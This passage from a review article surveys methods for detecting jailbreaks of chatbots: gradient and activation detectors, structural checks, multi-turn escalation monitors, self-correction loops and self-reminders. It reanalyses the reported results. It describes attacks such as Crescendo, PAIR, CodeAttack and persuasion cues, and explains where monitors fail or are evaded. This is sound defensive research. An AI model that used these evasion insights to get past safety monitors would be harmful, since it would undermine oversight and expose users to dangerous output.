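
*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) averages a model's attention patterns and activations over labelled jailbreaks and over harmless prompts, and finds consistent differences between the two in particular parts of the network. But a difference in averages doesn't show how many individual messages a detector would classify correctly. The two sets of prompts may also differ in length or style, and a detector would learn those differences just as readily.

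*TrajGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches. It measures Mahalanobis distances from a malicious region as well as a harmless one, so it needs examples of attacks. It repeats the measurement while the model is writing, which in principle lets the system stop an answer partway through. This could help against persuasion, since an answer may become dangerous even when the message didn't look unusual.

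A probe might be able to learn to recognise persuasion. In the Wharton experiments, the models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning traces, so they evidently had some internal representation of it. A probe might detect that representation where a general distance measure would lose it among thousands of other sources of variation. But it would probably also react to an honest user who flatters the chatbot, so its training would need to include both jailbreak attempts and honest flattery.

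### Gradient signatures

The next two methods measure how the model's behaviour would be affected by a slight change, either to the model's internal numbers or to the message.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each message with the reply "Sure" and computes the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds that reply. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much and in which direction the loss would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. The idea is that agreeing to a harmful request would require similar changes to these numbers whatever the request is, while agreeing to a harmless one would not.

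To find where this holds, they divide the gradients of Llama-2 7b into about 2.5 million slices and compare just two unsafe prompts with two safe ones. They keep the slices in which the unsafe prompts' gradients resemble each other and differ from those of the safe prompts. For a new message, they compute the cosine similarity between its gradients and the unsafe pattern in each of these slices, and flag the message if the average exceeds 0.25.

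GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts. Its reported precision of 85.6% implies that it also flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts, or about 13%, though XSTest deliberately includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users, GradSafe caught 66.7% of the unsafe messages, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. Llama Guard, a harm classifier trained on roughly 10,000 examples, caught 39.6% of them, with nearly the same share of false alarms.

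Neither dataset tests persuasion. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so much of what they measured is the ability to recognise a harmful subject. GradSafe also uses an unsafe pattern as its reference point and has no model of normal behaviour, so it is closer to a harm classifier with very few training examples than to an anomaly detector.

GradSafe performs unevenly on jailbreaks proper. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested it on hand-written attacks against the open model Guanaco-13B and reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. GradSafe's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.93, depending on the attack. In the same test, perplexity had an AUC of 0.008 on an attack that works by discouraging refusals, which means the attack almost always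 looked more normal than the harmless messages.

Gradient Cuff, the method of Hu and colleagues, changes the message instead of the model. It first obtains ten replies and computes f(x), the share that are not refusals. If fewer than half are answers, it rejects the message. Otherwise, it makes small random changes to the embedding (the numerical form in which the message enters the model) and estimates how sharply the model's willingness to answer changes:

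g(x) = Σᵢ [ (f(e + δuᵢ) − f(e)) / δ ] uᵢ

Here e is the message's embedding, each uᵢ is one of ten random directions, and δ is a small step. Gradient Cuff flags the message if the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold chosen using harmless questions. The whole procedure can require 110 replies to one message.

The researchers tested six attacks on each of two small models. With the false alarm limit set at 5%, Gradient Cuff stopped 88.3% of attacks on Llama-2 and 74.3% on Vicuna. It also refused 2.2% of harmless questions on Llama-2 and 3.4% on Vicuna, though these two rates are rough because the test set had only 100 harmless questions. The first step, which relies on the model's own refusals, stopped 69.8% of attacks on Llama-2 by itself. On Vicuna it stopped only 29.6%, so the gradient check accounted for more than half of the attacks stopped.

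Hu and colleagues did not test persuasive messages either, but their six attacks included PAIR and TAP. When they let some attackers adapt to the defence on Vicuna, detection of PAIR fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, while detection of GCG barely changed. On Llama-2, adapting did not help PAIR. The drop on Vicuna is worrying because a person who rephrases a persuasive argument after each refusal does by hand roughly what PAIR does automatically.

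*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that GradSafe is also ineffective against an adaptive attack designed to minimise its score. However, that attack uses the model's gradients, which a person typing into a hosted chatbot doesn't have.

### Checking whether the request survives simplification

Yin, Chen and colleagues argue in *DoubtProbe* (June 2026) that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but scatter or disguise the information needed to express it. Their method looks for inconsistency without access to the model's internals. A language model first breaks the message into a structured list of its contents. A second step rebuilds the request from that list alone. A third step compares the rebuilt request with the original and blocks the message if important content has disappeared or become vaguer.

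If someone has hidden a harmful request in a piece of code, for example, the list will probably leave part of it out. The rebuilt request will then lack that part, and the mismatch reveals the disguise. A separate semantic audit checks the original message for unsafe intent. The system blocks the message if it fails either the structural check or the audit, and holds back the chatbot's reply until both have finished.

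With Qwen2.5-72B as the model under attack, DoubtProbe reduced the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%. It refused 1.9% of all harmless requests and 1.6% of the 775 harmless requests that looked suspicious. With Llama-3.1-70B, the attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 4.4%, and DoubtProbe refused 4.6% of harmless requests.

The tests included no prompts from the persuasion taxonomy, but the separate results for each check are still informative. In the table, DAN is a collection of role-play prompts, and CodeAttack mostly hides requests in code-like structures. The first three columns show attack success on Qwen.

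| Defence | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Structural check only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Semantic audit only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The structural check almost eliminated CodeAttack but had almost no effect on DAN, because coherent English can be taken apart and rebuilt intact whether or not the request is harmful. Persuasive messages are also coherent English, so DoubtProbe's protection against them would have to come mainly from the semantic audit. That audit is a judgement of harm and the part of the system least like anomaly detection.

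The 24.9% for DAN also calls for caution. The structural check alone lowered DAN's success rate by only about 0.5 percentage points, so adding it to the semantic audit should have lowered the rate only from 32.6% to about 32%. The further drop suggests that results vary between runs, or that the audit worked differently in the full system. The 12.4% average that Yin and colleagues give for hand-written attacks makes the defence look even better, because it combines DAN with a set of prompts that never worked on Qwen in the first place.

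DoubtProbe held up moderately well when attackers could revise their prompts in response to it. Three automated methods succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. AutoDAN-GA, which evolves readable prompts by repeated mutation and selection, was the most successful.

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the four systems. Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate applies only to the particular combination of model, attack, defence, sample and judge that was tested. Results for the harm classifier Llama Guard 2 show how much this can matter. Hu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless questions, but in tests by Yin and colleagues, 59.1% of harmless requests were refused when it was in place. Different questions might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since many of the refused requests were ordinary instructions.

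### An unsafe reply can be perfectly ordinary

All of these methods assume that a successful attack leaves some abnormal trace. The Wharton experiments allow a rough check of how well the model's compliance alone would indicate an attack. The models gave at least partial help with drug synthesis in 51.3% of conversations with a persuasive cue and 35.3% without one.

Suppose that 1% of such requests use persuasion. The real share is unknown, so this is only an illustration. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are persuasive and the model complies with about 51 of them. It also complies with about 3,495 of the other 9,900. The probability that a request used persuasion, given that the model complied, is therefore:

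(0.01 × 0.513) / (0.01 × 0.513 + 0.99 × 0.353) ≈ 1.4%

Seeing the model comply raises the probability that the request used persuasion from 1% to only 1.4%, or to 1.8% for commitment, the most effective cue. Compliance is weak evidence of persuasion because the models often complied without it.

A better signal would help, but rare attacks are difficult for any monitor. If 1% of messages were persuasive attacks and Gradient Cuff caught them at the rate it caught other attacks on Llama-2, about 29% of its alarms would be real. With JailGuard's rates, about 6% would be.

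Persuasion also accounts for very little of the harm in this example. A perfect persuasion detector would stop only 51 of the 3,546 unsafe replies. The Wharton group's choice of substances made compliance higher than usual. But whenever a model often complies with a certain kind of harmful request, unsafe replies are part of its normal behaviour, and a monitor that looks for departures from that behaviour will not flag them.

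Judging whether a reply is harmful is a different task from judging whether it is unusual. A harm classifier should classify a drug recipe the same way however often the model produces one. An anomaly detector has no definition of prohibited content, so it can flag a harmless list of group names and miss the recipe. But it can also catch a hijacked spam filter whose only output is "not spam", which no harm classifier would flag.

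The reply is a promising place to look for harm because it does not contain the user's argument. A synthesis route contains much the same reagents and quantities whether the user claimed to be a chemist or simply asked. However, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) finds that two simple tools, searching for set phrases and OpenAI's moderation service, do not agree well with human judgements of whether a jailbreak succeeded. It also finds that many failed jailbreaks produce vague or empty answers, so a good judge has to consider both the reply's topic and whether the reply would help someone.

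The DoubtProbe results are the best argument for using both kinds of check. The semantic audit alone let through 8.7% of CodeAttack prompts. Adding the structural check reduced this to 0.1%, but raised the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests by 0.6 percentage points. Anomaly detection can also respond to a new kind of disguise before anyone has collected labelled examples of it. The harm judgement is needed for fluent requests that leave no structural trace. But DoubtProbe's audit reads the user's message, so these figures don't show how well a judge of the reply would do in its place.

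If a reply gives a usable synthesis route, that is reason enough to block it, even if nothing about the exchange was unusual. An anomaly alone is much weaker grounds for refusing, because if attacks are rare, honest users will set off most of the alarms. It would make more sense to use the alarm to trigger a slower and more careful reading of the reply.

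## Can a monitor that reads the whole conversation catch gradual escalation?

A monitor that scores each message separately gives a question the same score whether it opens a conversation or follows ten messages of preparation. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful request into parts that each look acceptable, or by starting with a harmless subject and moving towards the goal in small steps. Small steps can also make the model more likely to comply, as the commitment cue did in the Wharton experiments.

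*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this kind of failure by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks the provider's policy, every exchange in it scores below the per-message threshold, and a scoring function that also uses the earlier exchanges would score it above its own threshold. The last condition is met only if the history contains enough evidence. A harmful conversation whose history looks entirely innocent falls outside the definition, and no monitor of this type would catch it.

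### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest way to use the history is to add up small signs of risk until they amount to something. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this with a formula that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the risk score of turn t, k is an allowance for normal risk, and S starts at zero. A turn that scores above k increases S, and one that scores below k decreases it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a set level.

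Take an invented example with k = 0.25 and an alarm above 0.5, alongside an ordinary monitor that flags any single message scoring above 0.7:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score x(t) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative score S(t) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

No message scores near 0.7, but the cumulative score triggers the alarm at turn five. A harmless chat that scores a steady 0.3, perhaps because it is about medication, adds 0.05 to the cumulative score each turn and triggers the alarm at turn eleven. Raising k to 0.3 would prevent that false alarm, but the attack's cumulative score would then be only 0.50 at turn five, just too low to trigger the alarm. A harmless chat that scores a steady 0.35 would still trigger it at turn eleven.

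*SafeDream* (2026) applies this formula to multi-turn attacks. It first converts each risk score r to log-odds, ln(r/(1−r)), so that a score of 0.99 counts for much more than one of 0.9. It then subtracts the average log-odds found in harmless conversations, to keep the sum near zero when nothing is wrong. In a long harmless conversation, however, ordinary variation in the scores will eventually carry the sum past any alarm level. This happens because the sum can't fall below zero, so some of the effect of low scores is lost while high scores count in full. The amount subtracted therefore has to be somewhat higher than the harmless average.

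*SafeDream* also cites a proof that CUSUM detects a change with the least delay for a given false alarm rate. The standard proof assumes independent scores that switch once from one known pattern to another. Messages in a conversation depend on each other, and an attacker can choose how quickly to escalate, so the proof is only limited evidence that CUSUM would work as well here.

Averaging the scores instead would remove the effect of length, but an attack that stays mildly suspicious for 20 turns would then get the same score as a single mildly suspicious message (Corll, 2026, *Peak + Accumulation*). Corll's method combines the highest single score with the share of suspicious turns and the variety of warning signs, without using a language model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 real conversations. However, the attacks came from a collection of adversarial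 prompts, which may contain plainer warning signs than a slow escalation does.

### Tracking a state, or a web of connections

Adding up scores helps only if some of the messages look slightly suspicious by themselves. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) instead judge each message in light of what came before it. They borrow the barrier function from control theory, where engineers use it to keep a machine out of conditions from which it could become unsafe.

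Their monitor converts each user message into a vector u and keeps a running state x, a list of 768 numbers that starts at zero. A small neural network f updates the state after every message:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

A safety predictor then uses the previous state and the new message to estimate how a judge would rate the chatbot's answer on a five-point harm scale. Its output h is the probability of an unsafe rating minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. The monitor blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is an adjustable safety margin.

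The barrier function is the largest value of h + η over every message the user might plausibly send next. If that value is negative, then according to the model none of these messages can cause a jailbreak. In practice, the monitor can't check every possible message, so it checks only the one that arrives. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies only to an idealised version, and a provider would actually run a classifier that keeps track of the conversation so far.

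Hu, Robey and Liu trained the monitor on automated attacks against GPT-3.5 and tested it on several models. With GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of ActorAttack, which approaches the attacker's goal through related people and things, from 60.0% to 3.5%. It cut the success rate of Crescendo, which escalates from innocent questions, from 56.5% to 26.0%. GPT-4o's score on a test of general usefulness dropped from 9.35 to 8.77 out of ten.

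These results used a safety margin of only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the open model Llama-3-8B, raising the margin from zero to 0.001 halved Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%, but accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 64.5% to 46.7%. Evidently, many ordinary exam questions score within 0.001 of the boundary. In a worked example, the message that asked for something harmful scored 0.0002, and two earlier messages scored about −0.001. Because these scores are so close, small changes in the kind of messages users send could make the monitor much too strict or much too lax.

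*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, a system that represents the conversation as a graph. G-Guard extracts the people, things and ideas mentioned in each user message and links those that are related. It adds the message itself as another point, connected to everything it mentions, and merges the result with the graph from earlier turns. This can connect a vague follow-up question to a dangerous term that the user mentioned several messages earlier. A graph neural network, which interprets each point using its neighbours, then classifies the latest message. To help the network, G-Guard also finds the most similar question in a labelled database and adds it to the graph, marked as harmful or harmless.

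G-Guard's reported accuracy was 100% on conversations derived from HarmBench, 76% on JailbreakBench and 96% on a set written by ChatGPT. The 100% means little, because a classifier that flagged everything would probably have scored the same. Every method's accuracy on HarmBench equals the share of attacks it caught, which suggests that the set had no harmless examples. On JailbreakBench, about half the examples seem to have been harmless, and the reported precision and recall imply that G-Guard wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones.

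The labelled database and the tests both drew their questions from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, so G-Guard may have been looking up the same questions that the test conversations were built from. Without the database, its accuracy on JailbreakBench was 53%. Huang and colleagues generated the conversations using only ActorAttack, which works through connected entities, and an entity graph is best placed to detect those. The graph is a sensible way to preserve references across turns, but these tests don't show that it would catch an attacker who relies on rapport or repeated small requests.

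### Reasoning about where the conversation is going

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in August 2026, train the chatbot itself to assess the conversation before each reply. It writes out its assessment in four steps:

1. It lists any manipulation cues in the conversation so far, from a set of 11 that includes claims of authority, emotional pressure, rapport-building and gradual escalation.
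2. It makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and the best case for a manipulative one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

The two readings should stop the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive subject comes up, or from complying because the latest message sounds harmless.

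Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 attack conversations from five automated methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless ones that touched on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accurate scores, correct cues and appropriate replies. It penalised a one-point underestimate of the risk twice as heavily as a one-point overestimate.

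They tested the result on 120 harmful goals kept out of training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. It also includes their tests of the barrier function and of STAIR, a defence that reasons about safety but was not designed for multi-turn attacks. The last row gives the share of harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model answered in full, averaged across two benchmarks.

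| Attack | No defence | Barrier function | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
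| **Average** | **74.9%** | **50.6%** | **31.4%** | **14.5%** |
| Harmless requests answered | 93.0% | 87.5% | 53.1% | 93.3% |

The foot-in-the-door result matters most for persuasion, because that attack builds on small commitments and TRACE's training did not include it. The attack's success rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0%, so it still worked for one goal in five. The same training on Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer, cut average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the method doesn't seem to work only on Llama.

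The barrier function did much worse here than in its original tests. It stopped most ActorAttack and ICON conversations but barely affected X-Teaming, Chain-of-Attacks or foot-in-the-door. Crescendo still succeeded 60% of the time, even though the function's original training data included Crescendo conversations. Miah and colleagues were testing the function as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors did. Even so, the uneven results suggest that it detects particular styles of attack better than escalation in general.

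TRACE found at least one cue in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% at the seventh, and almost none in harmless conversations at any turn. Miah and colleagues conclude that the cues respond to manipulation and not to sensitive topics. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the harmless conversations seem to have been about ordinary subjects. The rise between turns may also be partly a selection effect, since some attacks stop once they succeed, leaving the less successful ones to reach turn seven.

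A provider that cannot retrain its chatbot could use a separate model to read the dialogue. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a moderator, trained on human-labelled conversations, that warns the chatbot about hidden intent. The paper reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success.

### Does gradient detection survive a conversation?

GradSafe compares the gradient of a single message with a stored unsafe pattern. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well this works when the attacker spreads the request over several turns.

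The experiment varied only how much text the detector scored at once. With a window of one, the detector scores each user message alone. With a window of three, it scores each message together with the two before it, and so on up to the whole history. The conversation's score is the highest that any window receives. The detector is not given the chatbot's replies, because it is meant to stop the conversation before the chatbot writes a harmful one.

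The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The comparison sets were 183 harmless conversations generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, chosen to match the attacks in length. With a window of three on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.98 against the generated conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. The best threshold for the generated set wrongly flagged 8.7% of that set and 90.9% of the real conversations.

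Some of this difference comes from length, because the generated conversations mostly had two turns. Some of the WildChat users were also attempting jailbreaks, so a few of the false alarms were arguably correct. Even so, the threshold is unusable because it flags nine in ten conversations.

The detector did worse on Llama when it scored more of the history together. The table gives its AUC against real conversations; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

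| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal by pulling the combined gradient away from the unsafe pattern, which hides the one message that would have matched it. This explanation fits the human attacks on Llama, where short windows did better even in conversations of seven or more user turns. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not fit Qwen, where all the results were poor and using the whole history was slightly better.

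Dilution also can't be the main reason that Crescendo escaped, because the detector was still at chance with a window of one, where nothing dilutes the signal. The researchers' other explanation is more convincing here: Crescendo's user messages are neutral and formal, and the harmful material appears in the replies, which the detector doesn't read. Real users can be emotional or discuss sensitive matters, so their messages often look more alarming than the attacker's. Nobody had designed the 149 successful Crescendo attacks to evade this detector; they escaped it as a side effect of being effective against the chatbot.

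Even in the best setting, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real conversations caught only about half of the human attacks. That is too weak a basis for blocking anyone, though it might be useful as one signal among several.

### How much history should a monitor read?

Other results suggest that history does help. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares scoring each user message alone with scoring it alongside all the earlier ones. Including the history raised accuracy from 77.2% to 89.3% and cut the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%. The improvement is substantial, but a monitor with that many false alarms is still unusable by itself.

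*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest figures for a separate classifier. The team, at the security company Zscaler, trained a model on 98,626 conversations. It reads the last 24 turns at most, counting user and chatbot messages separately. One part of the model summarises each turn, and another looks for patterns across the summaries, returning to the exact words where necessary. In a test of 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

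A Llama model caught 36.2% of attacks when it read only the last four turns and just 37.0% when it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, so the short window was not its main problem. A fairer test kept Zscaler's turn summaries but averaged them, ignoring their order. This cut the share of attacks caught from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised the false alarm rate to 4.6%.

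These findings can be reconciled with the gradient test, because more history seems to help a detector that has learned to use it but can harm one that hasn't. GradSafe's reference pattern comes from single prompts, so additional messages are mostly noise. Zscaler's classifier learned what an escalation looks like from tens of thousands of complete conversations.

Four turns is probably too few in any case. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a test of chatbots under multi-turn attack, finds that safety scores hold steady for three or four turns and then fall sharply. Any fixed limit also means losing part of a longer conversation. The Zscaler test conversations ran to as many as 102 turns, and the classifier discarded all but the last 24. G-Guard drops the parts of its graph that it considers least relevant, and Huang and colleagues accept that this can lose evidence scattered over a long conversation.

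Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 21% of harmless conversations with twelve user messages. A provider therefore has to set the threshold according to the false-alarm rate for whole conversations, allowing for their length. The survey *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends also measuring how early a monitor intervenes and whether its decision stays stable as new messages arrive. It notes a lack of standard tests for attackers who split their work between sessions, a tactic that would evade any score kept only within a single chat.

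### Harm before there is any drift

A monitor that looks for change has nothing to compare at the start of a conversation. Mishra and colleagues measure, among other signals, the distance in meaning between the user's opening purpose and the current turn. If the opening purpose is already harmful and the user keeps to the subject, that distance stays small. They also look for a falling rate of refusals, which takes several turns to measure.

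A provider needs both the per-message and cumulative checks, because the cumulative score has the same weakness. With the invented settings above, an opening message that scores 0.74 would exceed the per-message threshold of 0.7 but leave the cumulative score at 0.49, too low to trigger the alarm.

Attacks can also succeed quickly. The successful Crescendo conversations in the gradient test had a median of three user messages, and the shortest had one. *THRD* (2026) analyses the conversation history and also checks some of the chatbot's replies, but it checks a reply only after the user has received it, so the result affects the next turn. The reasoning is that a single partly helpful answer rarely completes the harm. That is reasonable when an attacker assembles information piece by piece, but the check comes too late if the first answer contains a full set of instructions.

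TRACE performs better because it can assess an opening message by its content. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that uses one message at a time, TRACE reduced the attack's success rate within three attempts from 67.5% to 11.7%. With ten attempts, the attack still succeeded on 38.3% of goals.

### Honest conversations deepen too

Legitimate conversations can also change subject and become more specific. A student may start with the history of a disease and end up asking how it damages cells, and a patient may go from general questions about a medicine to asking what dose would be dangerous. Both may thank the chatbot and build on its earlier answers. A monitor that treated these features as signs of attack would penalise people for using a chatbot well.

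Mishra and colleagues tested this by pairing each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length on a matching topic. A simple weighted combination of their signals, including drift, achieved an AUC of only about 0.60. Their measure of sensitive information was sometimes higher for harmless conversations than for attacks, because conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie contained more recognisable names and places than attacks on fictional targets. Drift appears to be weak evidence of an attack unless the monitor also considers where the conversation is heading.

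The choice of test conversations can hide this problem. In CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a monitor could score perfectly just by counting messages, as Mishra and colleagues show. They trained a classifier on their own matched conversations and tested it on human-written attacks and ordinary chats, all with three user messages. It reached an AUC of 0.92. This is encouraging, but the attacks and the chats came from different collections, so the classifier may have benefited from differences in subject.

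Hu, Salih and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding harmless conversations that grow more complex, change subject or run for a long time to both the training and test data. When they removed the part of the classifier that rechecks the exact wording, so that it relied on the pattern across turns, false alarms rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. They found that this version was reacting to the structure of harmless instructional conversations. Even at 2.8%, if one conversation in a hundred were an attack, only about a quarter of the alarms would be for real attacks.

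TRACE's 93.3% figure for harmless requests doesn't settle the matter either, because both benchmarks behind it use single prompts. They show that TRACE will answer a sensitive-looking question, but not how it treats someone who has worked up to one over eight messages. The limited answer it gives at risk score 3 may be its most useful feature for such people. The student could still learn how the disease damages cells while the chatbot withheld laboratory details, so mistakenly suspecting the student would do much less harm than it would if the chatbot refused to answer.

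## Can a chatbot catch and rewrite its own unsafe answer?

A monitor can let an exchange continue or interrupt it. A self-correction loop can also change the answer, so an honest user whose question led to a risky draft may still get something useful. In full, the loop runs as follows:

1. The chatbot writes a draft, which the user does not see.
2. The critic reads the draft and judges whether it is safe.
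3. If the critic finds it safe, the system releases it.
4. If not, the chatbot receives the criticism and writes a new draft.
5. The critic checks the new draft in the same way. If a fixed number of rounds passes without a safe draft, the system refuses.

Most published versions leave out at least one of these steps.

### How much risk a loop can remove

Suppose that a draft is unsafe with probability p, that the critic catches an unsafe draft with probability d, and that a rewrite is safe with probability r. In the simplest loop, the system rewrites a flagged draft once and releases the result. An unsafe draft then becomes a safe answer only if the critic catches it and the rewrite works, so the remaining risk is:

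p(1 − dr)

In the Wharton experiments, models complied at least partly in 51.3% of conversations with a persuasive cue. With p = 0.513 and d = r = 0.9, the remaining risk is about 0.10. The same numbers give different results for other ways of handling a flagged draft:

| What the system does with a flagged draft | Remaining risk | With p = 0.513, d = r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites it once and releases the result | p(1 − dr) | 0.097 |
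| Rewrites it once, checks again, and refuses if it is still unsafe | p(1 − d)(1 + d(1 − r)) | 0.056 |
| Refuses at once | p(1 − d) | 0.051 |

The second check removes almost half of the risk left by the simplest loop. Further rounds can't improve on this, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from unsafe first drafts that the critic missed. Refusing at once is slightly safer than any amount of rewriting, so rewriting is only worthwhile if it keeps more answers useful.

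The formulas assume that d and r don't depend on what made the draft unsafe. Their values come from average performance, but these drafts exist because something in the conversation overcame the model's training. If it also makes the critic more lenient, d will be lower on these drafts. With d = 0.5, the simplest loop leaves a risk of 0.28. The second check also assumes that the critic's errors on the rewrite are independent of its errors on the draft.

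### Reminding the model before it answers

In a self-reminder, the provider places a short instruction to act responsibly before the user's message and another after it. The method relies on the model to correct itself as it writes, without a critic or a second draft.

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions. The self-reminder cut the attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on GPT-3.5, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on safety training, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. The researchers infer that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values mentioned in the reminder. They had kept only prompts that succeeded more than 20% of the time on GPT-3.5,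 which partly explains why that model looks much weaker than GPT-4.

The reminder had little effect on most standard language tasks, though accuracy on one test of logical inference fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. A reminder that praised the model for being responsible worked slightly better than one that warned it, so the defence itself seems to benefit from a social cue.

These models are now several generations old, and the test is weak evidence about persuasion, since 57 of the 58 prompts told the model to adopt a persona exempt from the usual rules. A smaller test on private email addresses is more relevant. The reminder cut the success rate of a one-step jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%, but it cut the rate of a multi-step version, which includes a fabricated earlier agreement by the chatbot, only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Xie, Yi and colleagues suspect that the fabricated agreement weakens the reminder.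 If so, the agreement resembles the commitment cue, which had the largest effect in the Wharton experiments.

The best direct evidence on whether reminders protect against persuasion still comes from Zeng and colleagues. They wrote a system prompt to help GPT-4 resist persuasion, and it more than halved the success rate of persuasion-based jailbreaks.

### Examples in the prompt can weaken a reminder

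Providers often add sample exchanges to a system prompt to show the model how to answer. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) tested how such examples affect two kinds of safety instruction. A role prompt describes the model as a safe and harmless assistant, while a task prompt defines its task as giving safe answers. They combined each prompt with either three harmless exchanges or three in which the assistant refuses a harmful request.

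Without examples, both prompts worked well on small open models. On Qwen3-8B, the share of safe answers under attack rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with the role prompt and to 93.1% with the task prompt. The paper's main claim is that adding examples strengthens role prompts and weakens task prompts. It reports average changes of about +2 points for role prompts and −6.6 to −8.7 points for task prompts.

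But the averages for role prompts leave out the one model that ran in reasoning mode, while those for task prompts include it. Recalculating from the individual results gives a fairer comparison:

| Average change in safe answers (points) | Harmless examples | Examples of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, four models without reasoning | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Role prompt, all five models | +0.1 | −0.9 |
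| Task prompt, four models without reasoning | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| Task prompt, all five models | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Across the study's four datasets, the average changes were −0.6 and −0.9 points for role prompts and −3.0 and −4.0 points for task prompts, with wide variation between models. So examples do seem to weaken task prompts, but any benefit to role prompts is small.

Wang, Yang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that examples reinforce the model's sense of its role but draw its attention away from a task instruction. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands. A role prompt is in the same place at the start of the text, so the same examples should draw attention away from it too.

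In the worst case, adding three harmless example exchanges, such as a geography question and its answer, cut safe answers on Qwen-7B-Chat from 96.5% to 75.3%. A provider who adds examples for style should therefore test the safety instruction again. The six attacks in this study were mostly personas, forced openings and disguised wording, so nobody knows whether the examples would also reduce safe answers under persuasion attacks.

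### Asking the model to examine its finished reply

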